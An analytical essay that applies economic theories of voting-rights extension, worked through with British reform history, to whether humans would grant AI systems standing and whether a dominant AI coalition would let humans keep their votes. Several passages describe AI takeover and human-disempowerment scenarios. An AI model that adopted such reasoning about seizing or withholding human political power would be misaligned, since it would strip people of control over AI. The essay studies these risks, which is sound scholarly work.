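# What theories of voting-rights extension predict about AI and human political power

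## The puzzle of shared power and the two questions about AI

The franchise is the right to vote, or the set of people who hold that right. Theories of franchise extension try to explain why a group that runs a country would share power with people who have none. Economists and political scientists developed these theories largely to explain why Western European countries gave the vote to poorer men, and later to women, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

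The same theories bear on two questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Would humans, who now make all the rules, ever give AI systems their own place in law and politics? And if AI systems came to hold most of the power, would they let humans keep their votes?

### Britain from 1832 to 1928

A group that holds all political power sets the taxes, writes the property laws and picks the officials, and it has an obvious interest in continuing to do so. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why such a group would agree to wider voting if it brings higher taxes and more redistribution at the group's expense.

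A rich man in Britain in 1830 who expected a wider electorate to cost him money would have been right. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales also fell steeply. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, went from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of that fall to a growing share of skilled workers, so the vote does not explain all of it. Of the several answers to the puzzle, theirs is the best known. They argue that the rich feared a revolution and could prevent it only by extending the vote.

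The change took almost a century and came in five main steps. The Reform Act of 1832 loosened the property rules for voting and, as UK Parliament records, moved seats to industrial towns such as Manchester and Birmingham. It brought the electorate to 813,000, while another 23 million people had no vote. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, models the electorate in each constituency. Women and everyone under 21, about three-quarters of the population, could not vote. At most 16.6 per cent of adult men were on the register in 1847, and the true figure was probably nearer 15 per cent because some men could vote in more than one place. The share varied widely by constituency, with one man in 50 registered in the Irish county of Mayo and perhaps more than half in the English borough of Beverley.

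The Act of 1867 gave the vote to urban working men who met a property qualification. It increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. The secret ballot followed in 1872. The Act of 1884 applied the same household and lodger rules to the counties, but about 40 per cent of men and all women still could not vote, according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*.

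The largest increase in the electorate came in 1918, when virtually all men over 21 got the vote, as did women over 30 who met a property qualification. According to UK Parliament's *Women get the vote*, the electorate grew from eight to 21 million, including 8.5 million women. Women over 21 got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, which brought the number of eligible women to 15 million. By then nearly every British adult over 21 could vote, though some business owners and graduates kept a second vote until 1948, and 18-year-olds couldn't vote until 1969.

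Parliament passed every one of these Acts, and existing voters had elected the House of Commons that helped pass them. In 1867, the 1.4 million existing voters would still make up a little over half of the new electorate. In 1918, the eight million existing voters made up less than two-fifths of the new total, so the newcomers could outvote them.

### Elites, outsiders and kinds of power

The *elite* here is the group that currently decides who has political power. Before 1832, this was roughly the landowners who controlled Parliament. The term refers to a position rather than a social class, so the same person can move into the elite. A shopkeeper who got the vote in 1832 had been outside the elite the year before, but by 1867 he was helping to elect the members of Parliament who would decide whether his workmen could vote.

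An *excluded group* lives under the elite's decisions and has no formal say in them. British women before 1918 are an example. UK Parliament's *Influence and indifference* quotes the suffragette Emmeline Pankhurst as saying in 1908, "We are here in our efforts to become law-makers."

*Formal power* is power that laws and constitutions assign, such as a vote. *Actual power* comes from what a group can do or refuse to do, such as fight, strike or withhold money. Groups often have one without the other. After 1870 every German man over 25 had the right to vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson note that landlords controlled the voting in rural areas and that parliament could not appoint ministers. Farm labourers therefore had formal power, but their landlords' actual power made their votes count for very little.

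People can also have power without a vote, since workers who can't vote can still stop a factory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the ability to withhold labour as leverage that automation may take away. As a replacement, it proposes that the state give each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. The proposal implies doubt that votes alone would be enough.

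*Standing* means recognition as someone, or something, whose claims count. It comes in grades. The lowest is protection against cruelty, which many animals have. The second is private-law rights, which let people and corporations hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. The third is political rights, which let adult citizens of a democracy vote, hold office and take part in making the rules.

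An entity need not gain these grades of standing in order. A corporation can sue, though nobody thinks it can suffer. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that US courts enforce the contracts of immigrants whom federal law bars from voting in federal elections. AI systems have no standing of any grade. Under current law they are property, and an owner may copy, modify or destroy one at will.

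So a call for "AI rights" is ambiguous until we know which grade of rights it refers to. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that people may mean anything from basic protection against harm to owning property or even voting. Salib and Goldstein want private-law rights for capable AI systems to make humans safer, and their framework yields no strong prediction about the vote. Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI system could be a person, and about how its rights would be reconciled with the human right to protection from catastrophic harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses this conflict between rights.

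### The two cases, and a third that resembles them

In the first case, humans are the elite and AI systems are the excluded group. The question is whether humans would grant AI systems standing, and at what level. Treating humans as one actor is a simplification, because most people have no say in what an AI company does with its models. Salib and Goldstein make the same simplification, as is usual in models of war between states.

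In the second case, the elite is a *dominant AI coalition*, a set of AI systems, perhaps with human allies, that together hold enough economic and military power to decide who has a say. Humans would already have the vote under existing constitutions, so strictly speaking they would not yet be an excluded group. But much like the German farm labourer, they would have formal power with little actual power behind it. The question is whether they would keep this formal power.

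An elite can refuse a new right by doing nothing, but to cancel an existing one it has to act, by repealing a law or ignoring an election, and then face whatever resistance follows. This difference probably helps humans keep the rights they already have, though how much depends on what resistance they could still offer. Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't be used to study this, because it assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. They defend the assumption by arguing that once people have the vote and have formed parties, shutting them out is difficult. That is reasonable for Britain but less so for France, where by their own account new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, a year after universal male suffrage began.

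People can also lose political power while keeping their votes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons, overtake humans at almost all remaining work and come to outnumber them among the electorate. Humans keep the right to vote but end up with little political power, even if they vote as a bloc. The arithmetic is the same as in 1918, except that copying an AI system takes far less time than raising a child. The first case can therefore turn into the second, since humans who gave the vote to enough AI systems would also be deciding how much their own votes count.

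Some writers assume that humans will keep the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), for example, treats politics as the remedy for some forms of human disempowerment, on the ground that "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." The second case concerns whether humans would retain that power.

A few humans might also rule everyone else through obedient AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator with a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots, able to put down any uprising. This resembles the second case, but the elite is human and the machines are its instruments. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes this possibility from AI systems seizing power themselves. It needs separate treatment because a human ruler has human wants and fears. The border is not sharp,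 since a dominant AI coalition may have human allies. The two cases differ in who decides who has a say, so a dictatorship becomes an example of the second case if its robots stop taking orders.

| Situation | Elite | Excluded group, or group at risk of exclusion | What that group starts with | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Humans as a whole | AI systems | No standing; they are property | Will the elite grant standing? |
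| Second case | A dominant AI coalition | Humans | Votes, property, legal protection | Will humans keep their votes? |
| Third situation | A few humans with obedient AI | All other humans | In a democracy, the same | Will the others keep their votes? |

By the end of 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest systems work as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Salib and Goldstein report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects human-level AI before 2029, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it an even chance by 2030. If either forecast is roughly right, legislatures elected in the next few years will have to deal with the first question, and conceivably the second.

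### Living well without a vote

The second case is about political power, which is a separate question from whether humans would survive or be comfortable. Bales keeps these questions apart by distinguishing three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good day-to-day lives. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. This is broader than losing the vote, since it would include people whose ballots change nothing.

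One of these can happen without the others. An AI system that wanted human labour might get it by paying wages. One that feared human interference might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Neither policy would have to make daily life much worse, and under either one humans could be healthy and rich but have no say in important decisions.

Many people in history have had material security without political power. A wealthy British widow in 1900 could own a factory but could not vote for the Parliament that taxed it. Germany's rulers built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while keeping control of the government, which Acemoglu and Robinson interpret as an elite using transfers to avoid sharing power. Similarly, if a dominant AI coalition fed and housed everyone, we would know a good deal about human welfare but not whether humans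 still had a say in government.

The harder question is whether comfort without a vote is secure. Salib and Goldstein consider this for AI systems that have property but no political rights. A future human government could tax these systems so heavily that their property became worthless, which is an argument for giving them a vote. But few governments do this to foreign corporations or resident non-citizens, because it would destroy the trade that made their property rights worth granting. The same reasoning seems to apply equally well if AI systems hold power and humans have property but no vote. In both cases, though, it protects a group only while the elite gains from dealing with it. Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights would do little good if humans ran out of things worth trading.

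### Published applications and inferences

Most published work applying theories of democratisation to AI deals with the third situation. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) builds on the older model of revolution to study a state that serves the owners of capital and may face a revolt by workers as machines take over their tasks. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) examines the conditions that allowed modern democracies to arise and last, and the possibility that automation will remove them. In both works, the rulers and the ruled are human.

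Salib and Goldstein's formal model of humans and AI systems addresses the first case. Part of it resembles the literature on voting, because AI systems would have reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring rights that burden humans. But the model is based on theories of war and contains little about the vote. Using the franchise models to predict whether humans would give AI systems political rights is therefore an inference from those models, and it does not appear in any of the works named here.

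The second case has even less research to support it. Bales draws on the philosophy of power rather than the history of suffrage to work out what AI power might do to humans. Any conclusion about whether fear of revolt or rivalry within the elite would lead a dominant AI coalition to respect human votes is again an inference, and a less secure one, because the franchise models all assume that the elite consists of people.

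## How fear of revolt can lead a ruling group to give up votes

A government that fears revolt can promise lower taxes or cheaper bread and still fail to calm a crowd. Once the crowd has gone home, the government will still make the laws but will no longer have a reason to keep its promise. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which people don't believe a promise because whoever makes it will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

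Acemoglu and Robinson argue that extending the vote allows redistribution to continue after the threat of revolt has passed. The elite transfers money only while it fears revolt, but people with the vote can set taxes themselves in later years, when the elite no longer fears them. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, describes the bargain as an exchange between two kinds of power. The elite gives the crowd formal power, and in return the crowd doesn't use the actual power it has now, which is poorly organised and therefore likely to be more temporary than formal power. Fearon and Francois (2021), summarising the same account, describe the threat of revolution as periodic, an assumption on which most of the model's results depend.

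### The rich, the poor and the tax ceiling

The model has two groups, the poor and a rich elite. The poor make up a share λ of the population, more than half, and each of them owns wealth h. Each member of the elite owns more. Average wealth in the population is H. Wealth combines land, machines and skills.

A unit of wealth produces A if its owner uses it in the market economy, where the government can tax the output. It produces a smaller amount, B, if the owner uses it at home, where the government can't tax the output. Everyone pays the same tax rate, and the government divides the revenue equally among them, so any tax moves income from rich to poor.

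Home production limits how high the tax can go. Suppose a unit of wealth produces A = 1 in the market and B = 0.6 at home. At a tax rate of 41 per cent, an owner keeps 0.59 in the market but could have 0.60 at home, so owners move all their wealth out of the market and the government collects nothing. The highest workable rate is therefore (A − B)/A, or 40 per cent here, and even a government elected by the poor would stop at that rate.

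The poor can also revolt. A revolt always succeeds and takes everything from the rich, but only a share μ of the country's wealth survives it. In most periods μ is zero, so the poor would gain nothing from a revolt and don't attempt one. Each period has the same probability q of being dangerous, meaning that μ is positive, whatever happened in the period before. A war or a slump might make a period dangerous.

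Each period runs in this order:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it sets the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate, because they are the majority.
4. Owners put their wealth to use in the market or at home, and everyone receives their income.

The elite's offer in the second step covers only the current period. The elite cannot sign a contract about next period's tax, which is how the commitment problem is represented in the model.

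### What each outcome is worth to the poor

In this example, average wealth is 1 and 80 per cent of people are poor, with 0.25 each, so each rich person has 4. In a dangerous period, μ is 0.4. People discount the future by a factor β of 0.9, so income one period from now is worth nine-tenths as much as the same income today.

If the elite concedes nothing, a poor person earns Ah, or 0.25 per period. After a revolt, the poor share what survives, and each gets μAH/λ = 0.4/0.8 = 0.50 per period forever. Under the *revolution constraint*, the elite must offer the excluded group at least what a revolt would give it. Because 0.25 is less than 0.50, the elite has to offer something.

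If the poor get the vote, they set the tax at its ceiling. Each poor person then receives Bh + (A − B)H = 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, which is more than a revolt would give them. A rich person's income falls from 4 to 2.8, but a revolt would leave the rich with nothing.

The elite's other option is to keep power and pay transfers whenever a revolt threatens. The most it can pay in a dangerous period is what a democracy would pay, so the poor get 0.55 in that period. In a calm period the elite pays nothing and they are back to 0.25. With β at 0.9, the present period carries a weight of 0.1 and all later periods together carry 0.9. The present period is dangerous, or there would be nothing to discuss. Of the later ones, a share q will be dangerous as well. The average is

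0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × [0.55q + 0.25(1 − q)] = 0.28 + 0.27q.

In symbols this is Bh + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h). The subtracted term is the income the poor expect to lose in calm periods, when the elite stops paying.

Transfers are worth as much to the poor as a revolt when 0.28 + 0.27q = 0.50, which gives q* = 0.22/0.27, or about 0.81. In general, q* = 1 − (D − R)/(βG), where D is the per-period value of democracy, R is the value of revolt, and G is the gain to a poor person from a tax at the ceiling. Below q*, transfers are too rare to satisfy the poor, so the elite must extend the vote to prevent a revolt. Above q*, transfers are enough, and the elite keeps power because paying sometimes always leaves it better off than paying every period.

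The threshold moves a good deal with μ, the share of wealth that survives a revolt:

| Share surviving a revolt (μ) | Value of revolt to a poor person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Below 0.25 | The elite concedes nothing |
| 0.20 to 0.224 | 0.25 to 0.28 | Transfers are enough, however rare the threat |
| 0.30 | 0.375 | Transfers are enough if q is above about 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | Transfers are enough if q is above about 0.81 |
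| Above 0.44 | Above 0.55 | The poor revolt even if they get the vote |

So the elite shares power only when a revolt would be moderately destructive. If a revolt would destroy nearly everything, the poor can't credibly threaten one. If it would destroy little, they would rather seize control of the country than accept the vote.

Greater inequality makes a ruling group more likely to extend the vote. With μ at 0.4 and average wealth unchanged, raising each poor person's wealth from 0.25 to 0.35 lowers the threshold from 0.81 to about 0.53. If each poor person already had 0.50, they would gain nothing from a revolt. A lower tax ceiling can make the vote too small a concession to prevent revolt. If B were 0.7 instead of 0.6, no government could tax above 30 per cent, and democracy would be worth only 0.475 to a poor person, less than the 0.50 they would get from a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson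 conclude more generally that revolutions are harder to prevent where the poor would gain little from democracy.

### A correction to the main result

The main proposition of the 2000 paper is that the elite always extends the vote when q is below q* and always uses transfers when q is above it. Acemoglu and Robinson circulated a correction as a working paper in 2018. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a comment on that correction, identifies this proposition as the one corrected.

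The example above shows a problem with the clean switch. (The figures in the next two paragraphs follow from the model's equations and come from neither publication.) Let q be 0.5, and suppose that everyone expects the elite to extend the vote whenever a revolt threatens. It would then be cheaper for the elite to pay the full transfer today, keep power, and put off extending the vote until the next dangerous period. The poor would accept, because with the vote coming soon this is worth about 0.525 per period to them, more than the 0.50 from a revolt. But the elite will have the same reason to delay next time. If it always delays, the poor never get the vote, the arrangement is worth only 0.415 to them, and they revolt.

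When q is between about 0.31 and 0.81, neither "always extend" nor "never extend" is stable. Instead, the elite chooses at random whether to extend the vote when threatened, and the poor occasionally revolt when it refuses. The chance of extension falls from certainty at 0.31 to zero at 0.81. At 0.5 it is a little under 40 per cent, and the poor revolt after roughly one refusal in thirty. Below 0.31 the original result holds. Rarer threats still make extension more likely, but the chance changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold, and some revolts happen that the original proposition rules out.

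Acemoglu and Robinson address a different objection in an appendix. In their main model, the poor look only at the current period and never punish the elite for having stopped payments in the past. If the poor could do so, the prospect of a revolt at the next opportunity might keep the elite paying something in quiet years. Allowing for this lowers the threshold, which falls from 0.81 to about 0.44 in the example under the appendix's formulas. The commitment problem remains, because when threats are rare enough, the elite does better to stop paying at once and concede the vote when danger returns.

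### Why a permanent threat may win no votes

In the model, better organised groups get the vote later, contrary to what one would expect. If a group can threaten revolt in every period, the elite will keep paying it because they will continue to fear it. The elite's promise of future payments is therefore believable, and the group doesn't need the vote to secure them.

If q is 1, the elite can hold off a revolt with a tax of about 33 per cent, which gives each poor person exactly 0.50. If q is 0.2, the poor get nothing until the first dangerous period, but then they get the vote, set the tax at 40 per cent and receive 0.55 from then on. The group with the weaker threat ends up with more income as well as political power. It rejects an offer that a stronger group would take because, if it lets a dangerous period pass, it may not see another for years.

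Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain and France extended the franchise in the nineteenth century while Germany under Bismarck built a welfare state without redistributing political power, even though the left was stronger in Germany. Germany had a strong labour movement and by far the largest left-wing party on the continent, the Social Democrats, whereas Britain and France had no strong socialist party and their unions were weak. In the model's terms, q was high in Germany, so the workers could expect the payments to continue. One historian they quote describes the aim of Bismarck's programme as avoiding revolution "through timely social reform".

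This is a neat fit, but I would not put much weight on it, or rather, nobody should until two difficulties are cleared up.

The size of a socialist party is a poor measure of how often workers could have overthrown the state. German men could also already vote, though the vote gave them little power, so the contrast with Britain holds only if "the vote" means control over taxes and ministers, as it does in the model. Prussia, the largest German state, grouped voters into three classes by the tax they paid. Toscani (2013), in *Why High Human Capital Makes Good Revolutionaries*, points out that one person who paid a third of all taxes could in principle have chosen a third of the electors alone.

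Germany became a democracy in 1919, after its army had collapsed and parts of it had mutinied. The model can accommodate this by treating it as a rise in μ, what a revolt would win. If q is 0.5, transfers are enough when μ is 0.3, but not if a lost war raises μ to 0.4. Similarly, Sweden's Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 but gave way after the workers' protests of November 1918.

France fits this theory less well because the elite conceded the vote only after a revolution had overthrown the monarchy in February 1848, too late to prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson still count France as a case in which the threat of revolution forced the elite to extend the vote, and crowds in Paris did push reluctant republican leaders into accepting universal male suffrage.

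An elite may also be able to reduce the threat permanently without sharing power. In a version of the model where people can invest, a large enough transfer lets the poor build up wealth of their own. Inequality then stops growing, and later threats are no harder to buy off than the first. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest South Korea and Taiwan as examples. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its own between 1949 and 1953, both with communist China in mind. Neither became a democracy until much later.

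### Earl Grey and the Reform Act of 1832

Acemoglu and Robinson document Britain's case most fully. Unrest came in bursts: the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816, the Spa Fields riots of 1816, the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing riots in the countryside in 1830. Parliament passed the first Reform Act in 1832. In the 1850s, after the Chartist movement for working men's votes had faded, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the franchise again, but the Commons refused. Parliament passed the second Reform Act in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866. This timing is consistent with the idea that elites concede under threat and lose interest when the threat is gone.

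Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known evidence is a remark by Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed the 1832 Act: "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the quotation against the parliamentary record. Grey spoke these words on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, before there was a bill. Acemoglu and Robinson join them to his rejection of universal suffrage, which comes from a newspaper of November 1831, and present the two as a single statement introducing the bill in 1831. Russell, not Grey, introduced all three versions of the bill.

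Osborne's more serious argument is that Grey used "revolution" to mean a sweeping change to the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On this reading, Grey offered a small reform so that the public would stop asking for a large one.

The debate in Hansard's *HL Deb 22 November 1830 vol 1 cc604-18* gives Osborne a good deal of support. The Earl of Radnor had warned that the country would reject a narrow reform as insufficient. Grey replied that people who would reject it "expect revolution and not reform", referring to what radical reformers wanted. He did mention riots in the same speech, but said he was resolved "to suppress them with severity and vigour" wherever outrages occurred in the farming districts. But he also said that Parliament had lost the people's confidence, and that the safety of the country and the preservation of the government depended on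 restoring it. That concern is close to a fear of revolt, even if he used "revolution" to mean something else.

The events that followed are better evidence than the speech. The first bill passed its main vote in the Commons on 22 March 1831 by 302 to 301, then ran into trouble in committee. Grey called an election and won it. The second bill passed the Commons comfortably, but the Lords rejected it on 7 October by 41 votes, and riots followed. The Lords passed a third bill only after the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition. They therefore gave way after real disorder, but the direct cause was a threat to their majority, not to their lives. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) reports that violent unrest in towns had some influence on the Commons vote of March 1831 and that unrest in the countryside had none.

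The 1832 Act also fits the model poorly because extension in the model is all or nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson say that giving the vote to too few of the poor to form a majority would have no value as a commitment, because the rich would still set the taxes. The Act did not come close to giving the poor a majority. Fielding, in *The 'Great' Reform Act of 1832*, describes its purpose as giving middle-class men the vote so that working-class men need not have it. According to a newspaper letter by Lexden, Grey told William IV that the bill would work "rather favourably than otherwise for the landed interest".

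Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual extensions, and Toscani builds such a model. In his version, the elite looks for the group it can dissuade from revolt with the smallest concession. Middle-class people who live off small properties could lose them in a revolt, so a limited extension is enough to win their support. People who live off their education are harder to win over because they would keep their skills after a revolt. As more of the middle class came to live off education, the elite had to turn to the poor instead, which took a much larger extension. This would explain why the British franchise grew in steps. It also means that the 1832 Act is evidence for a broader theory of concessions under threat, not for the two-group model as it stands.

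### Four assumptions that carry the result

In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson admit to using Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". Four of the simplifications in their 2000 model matter a great deal once the elite or the excluded group changes.

In the model, a revolt always succeeds when it is possible. If it could fail and leave the rebels with nothing, it would be worth less to the poor. In the example, a revolt that succeeded half the time would be worth 0.25 instead of 0.50. The poor already earn 0.25, so the elite would not need to concede anything.

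Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor act as one. They justify this by supposing that rebels can deny the spoils to anyone who stays at home, so nobody gains by letting others take the risks. They set aside the separate problem that people may stay at home because they expect everyone else to. The 1832 Act suggests a further weakness in the assumption, since an elite that can win over part of the opposition may not have to satisfy the rest.

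The model leaves out repression. The elite can hand out money or share power, but it can't call out the army, as Grey was ready to do. In the example, extending the vote costs each rich person 1.2 out of an income of 4. An elite that could put down every revolt for less than that would probably do so instead, so the prediction depends heavily on the cost of soldiers, human or automated.

The argument also depends on the elite being unable to take the vote back. If it could do so as soon as unrest ended, a promise of votes would be no more credible than a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, adds coups to the model for this reason.

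### The conditions in general form

Nothing in the mathematics requires landlords and labourers. Stated for any elite and any excluded group, fear of revolt leads to shared political power when all of the following hold:

- The excluded group can at times do the elite more harm than sharing power would. Otherwise the elite can simply refuse.
- The excluded group would gain from using that power, after counting what the conflict destroys. If it would lose, its threat is empty.
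- Its opportunities are infrequent, so that it can't expect the elite to keep paying. A group that is always dangerous may get a steady income and no vote.
- The vote gives real control over the decisions that matter, and the elite can't easily cancel it later. A vote without that control secures nothing.
- What the excluded group can get by voting is worth at least as much to it as what it could seize. If not, it will fight even after an offer of the vote.
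- The elite has no cheaper way out, such as repression, or a deal with part of the excluded group that leaves the remainder too weak to revolt.

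## How rivalry inside the ruling group can bring outsiders in

Real elites disagree among themselves, and one faction may gain by giving the vote to people who could never have forced their way in. The revolution model leaves this out because it assumes that every member of the elite has the same wealth and wants the same policy. There are at least four accounts of how rivalry within an elite can widen the vote. They differ on who gains from a wider vote and how wide it will become, so evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

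### Choosing voters for their loyalty or their interests

In the simplest account, a party gives people the vote because it expects their support. The historian Himmelfarb explained Britain's Reform Act of 1867 in roughly this way in *The Politics of Democracy*. She wrote that the Conservatives, or Tories, were democratic because "they assumed the demos was Tory" (*demos* is Greek for "the people"), a line quoted in Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). Aidt and Franck trace the idea to Himmelfarb and also find it in the work of the political scientist Ruth Collier, where it is one of several paths to democracy.

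A party may also want new voters whose loyalty it can't count on. *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) models a country of landowners, factory owners, industrial workers and farm workers. Two parties compete over how much to tax everyone to promote industry, for example by building railways. Landowners want to spend nothing, factory owners want to spend something, and industrial workers want to spend more. Farm workers want to spend less than industrial workers do, and perhaps nothing. Both parties promise the spending preferred by the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend. Each party therefore wins half the time, however wide the franchise is. But the party in power can change who the median voter is by changing who can vote.

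Suppose that 30 landowners and 40 factory owners have the vote. The landowners want the least spending, so the median voter is a factory owner who wants less spending than most factory owners do. If the factory owners' party adds 30 industrial workers, who want the most spending, they offset the landowners and the median voter becomes a typical factory owner. More workers would pull spending above what the typical factory owner wants, so the party stops there. The landowners' party never wants a partial extension. If landowners outnumber factory owners, it keeps all workers out. If they don't, but farm workers are numerous and want low spending, it gives everyone the vote so that the countryside outvotes the towns.

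This helps explain why German men had the vote so early. Bismarck, a conservative, introduced universal male suffrage in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the new empire in 1871. Llavador and Oxoby argue that he expected peasants to vote with their landlords against the urban liberals. When socialists began to benefit instead, he responded with the anti-socialist laws of 1878. In Denmark, a Liberal prime minister froze electoral reform once he suspected his party wouldn't gain from it.

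Britain fits the model less well than Llavador and Oxoby suggest. The Conservatives were the party of the landowners, so under the model they should have wanted votes for everyone or for no workers. But in 1867 they gave the vote to workers in the towns and left out the farm labourers, who had to wait until 1884.

### Sewers instead of bribes

When a party extends the vote to people it expects to support it, the rival part of the elite loses. Lizzeri and Persico show how a wider vote could instead benefit most of the elite, and almost all of the elite in the simplest case.

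In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone has £1 but only 50 can vote. A sewer would cost the whole £100 and be worth £3 to each resident. Two parties compete, and the second hears the first one's promise before making its own. If the first party promises the sewer, the second can promise to tax everyone £1 and give £3.03 to each of 33 voters. Those 33 prefer the cash, so the second party wins by 33 votes to 17. The other 17 voters and the 50 people without a vote get nothing, and the town has no sewer.

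If all 100 people can vote, the second party still has only £100 to give away. That would buy the same 33 votes and lose the election by 67 to 33, so the party does better to promise the sewer too. The 33 favoured voters each end up 3p worse off, while the 17 neglected ones each gain £3. An original voter who doesn't know which group he will fall into has good reason to want reform, because the sewer is worth £3 to him and the cash is worth only £2 on average.

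A wider vote helps the 50 voters only if the sewer is worth between £2 and £4 to each person. If it is worth less, they do better by sharing out the town's money among themselves. If it is worth more, no offer of cash can win a majority even among the 50, so they get their sewer without any reform.

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, the elite is no longer close to unanimous about widening the franchise. Parties spend most on voters who switch sides easily, and these voters never favour reform. Loyal voters get little because their own party can take them for granted. When public projects become valuable enough, these neglected voters are a majority of the elite and would approve a wider franchise in a referendum. Getting a party to propose reform is harder, because it helps the voters whom parties find least worth courting. For a party to propose it, some loyal supporters of the other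 party would have to care enough about future elections to switch parties.

Lizzeri and Persico argue that the growth of British cities raised the value of public projects. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it spread from poor districts to rich ones. Many town councils chose their own members, rented public land to them cheaply and spent the income on feasts. In 1822, Lord John Russell, a leading reformer, had tallied votes in Parliament on spending that he considered wasteful. By his count, members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had voted 19 to 1 in favour, while members for boroughs with more than 5,000 had voted 66 to 47 against.

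Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Local authorities asked for £11 million in subsidised loans for sanitary work between 1848 and 1870, then £84 million between 1871 and 1897. But poor relief fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. Parliament also narrowed the franchise for the bodies that ran poor relief, and from 1834 a rich property owner could cast up to six votes in their elections. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the elite widened the vote to appease the poor.

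Lizzeri and Persico's account also seems to conflict with Acemoglu and Robinson's account of rising taxes after reform, but their figures cover different years. Lizzeri and Persico's mostly end in 1890 or 1900, when taxes were still a smaller share of national income than in 1800. Acemoglu and Robinson's run to 1927, by which time Liberal governments had introduced pensions and unemployment insurance. Both accounts may be right, with spending on sewers coming first and redistribution later.

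The timing also fits Lizzeri and Persico's theory poorly. The heaviest sanitary spending came after 1867, a generation after the first Reform Act. Some historians blame shopkeepers on the town councils, who resisted the cost until the later reforms diluted their power. We also can't infer why anyone voted for reform from the spending that followed it, although Russell's speech shows that at least one important reformer was concerned about waste and patronage. Lizzeri and Persico don't claim to have the whole explanation, and they think the threat of revolution mattered as well.

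### Allies for a faction that expects to lose power

A faction in government may expect to lose office later. Acemoglu and Robinson model this case with an upper and a middle class that take turns in government and a lower class that has no vote. Middle-class incomes are below the average because a few very rich people pull it up. The middle and lower classes therefore both gain from a tax whose revenue the government shares out equally.

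Suppose the middle and upper classes each govern half the time. If the lower class gets the vote, it will govern 40 per cent of the time and the other two classes 30 per cent each. The middle class loses some power, but the lower class wants the same tax, so the tax applies 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. If the average income is 1 and a middle-class income is 0.8, a 40 per cent tax with the revenue shared equally gives each middle-class person a net gain of 0.08 whenever it applies. Extending the vote therefore raises their expected gain from 0.04 to 0.056. If a middle-class income were 1.2, the same tax would cost each of them 0.08, so they would keep the lower class out.

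Unlike a party seeking votes, this faction can gain even if every newcomer votes for someone else. It only needs to want roughly what the newcomers want and to fear the upper class more than it fears the newcomers.

Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign of this in Britain. Apart from a few radicals such as John Bright, middle-class politicians expected a working-class vote to cost them money. Lord Elcho, who led Liberal resistance to reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Sweden comes closer, because its Liberals, who partly represented the middle class, formed a coalition with the Social Democrats to force full democracy on the Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson discount the example because the Swedish Liberals also included workers and left-wing groups. That description of the party is fair, but it still made the kind of alliance that the three-class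 model describes.

### New wealth and the fear of seizure

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the demand for political rights comes from people who are already doing well. As an economy grows, merchants and manufacturers acquire a lot of property that the state could tax or seize, while an older elite still controls the state. The merchants and manufacturers want representation to protect their property from the government, which they fear more than they fear the poor.

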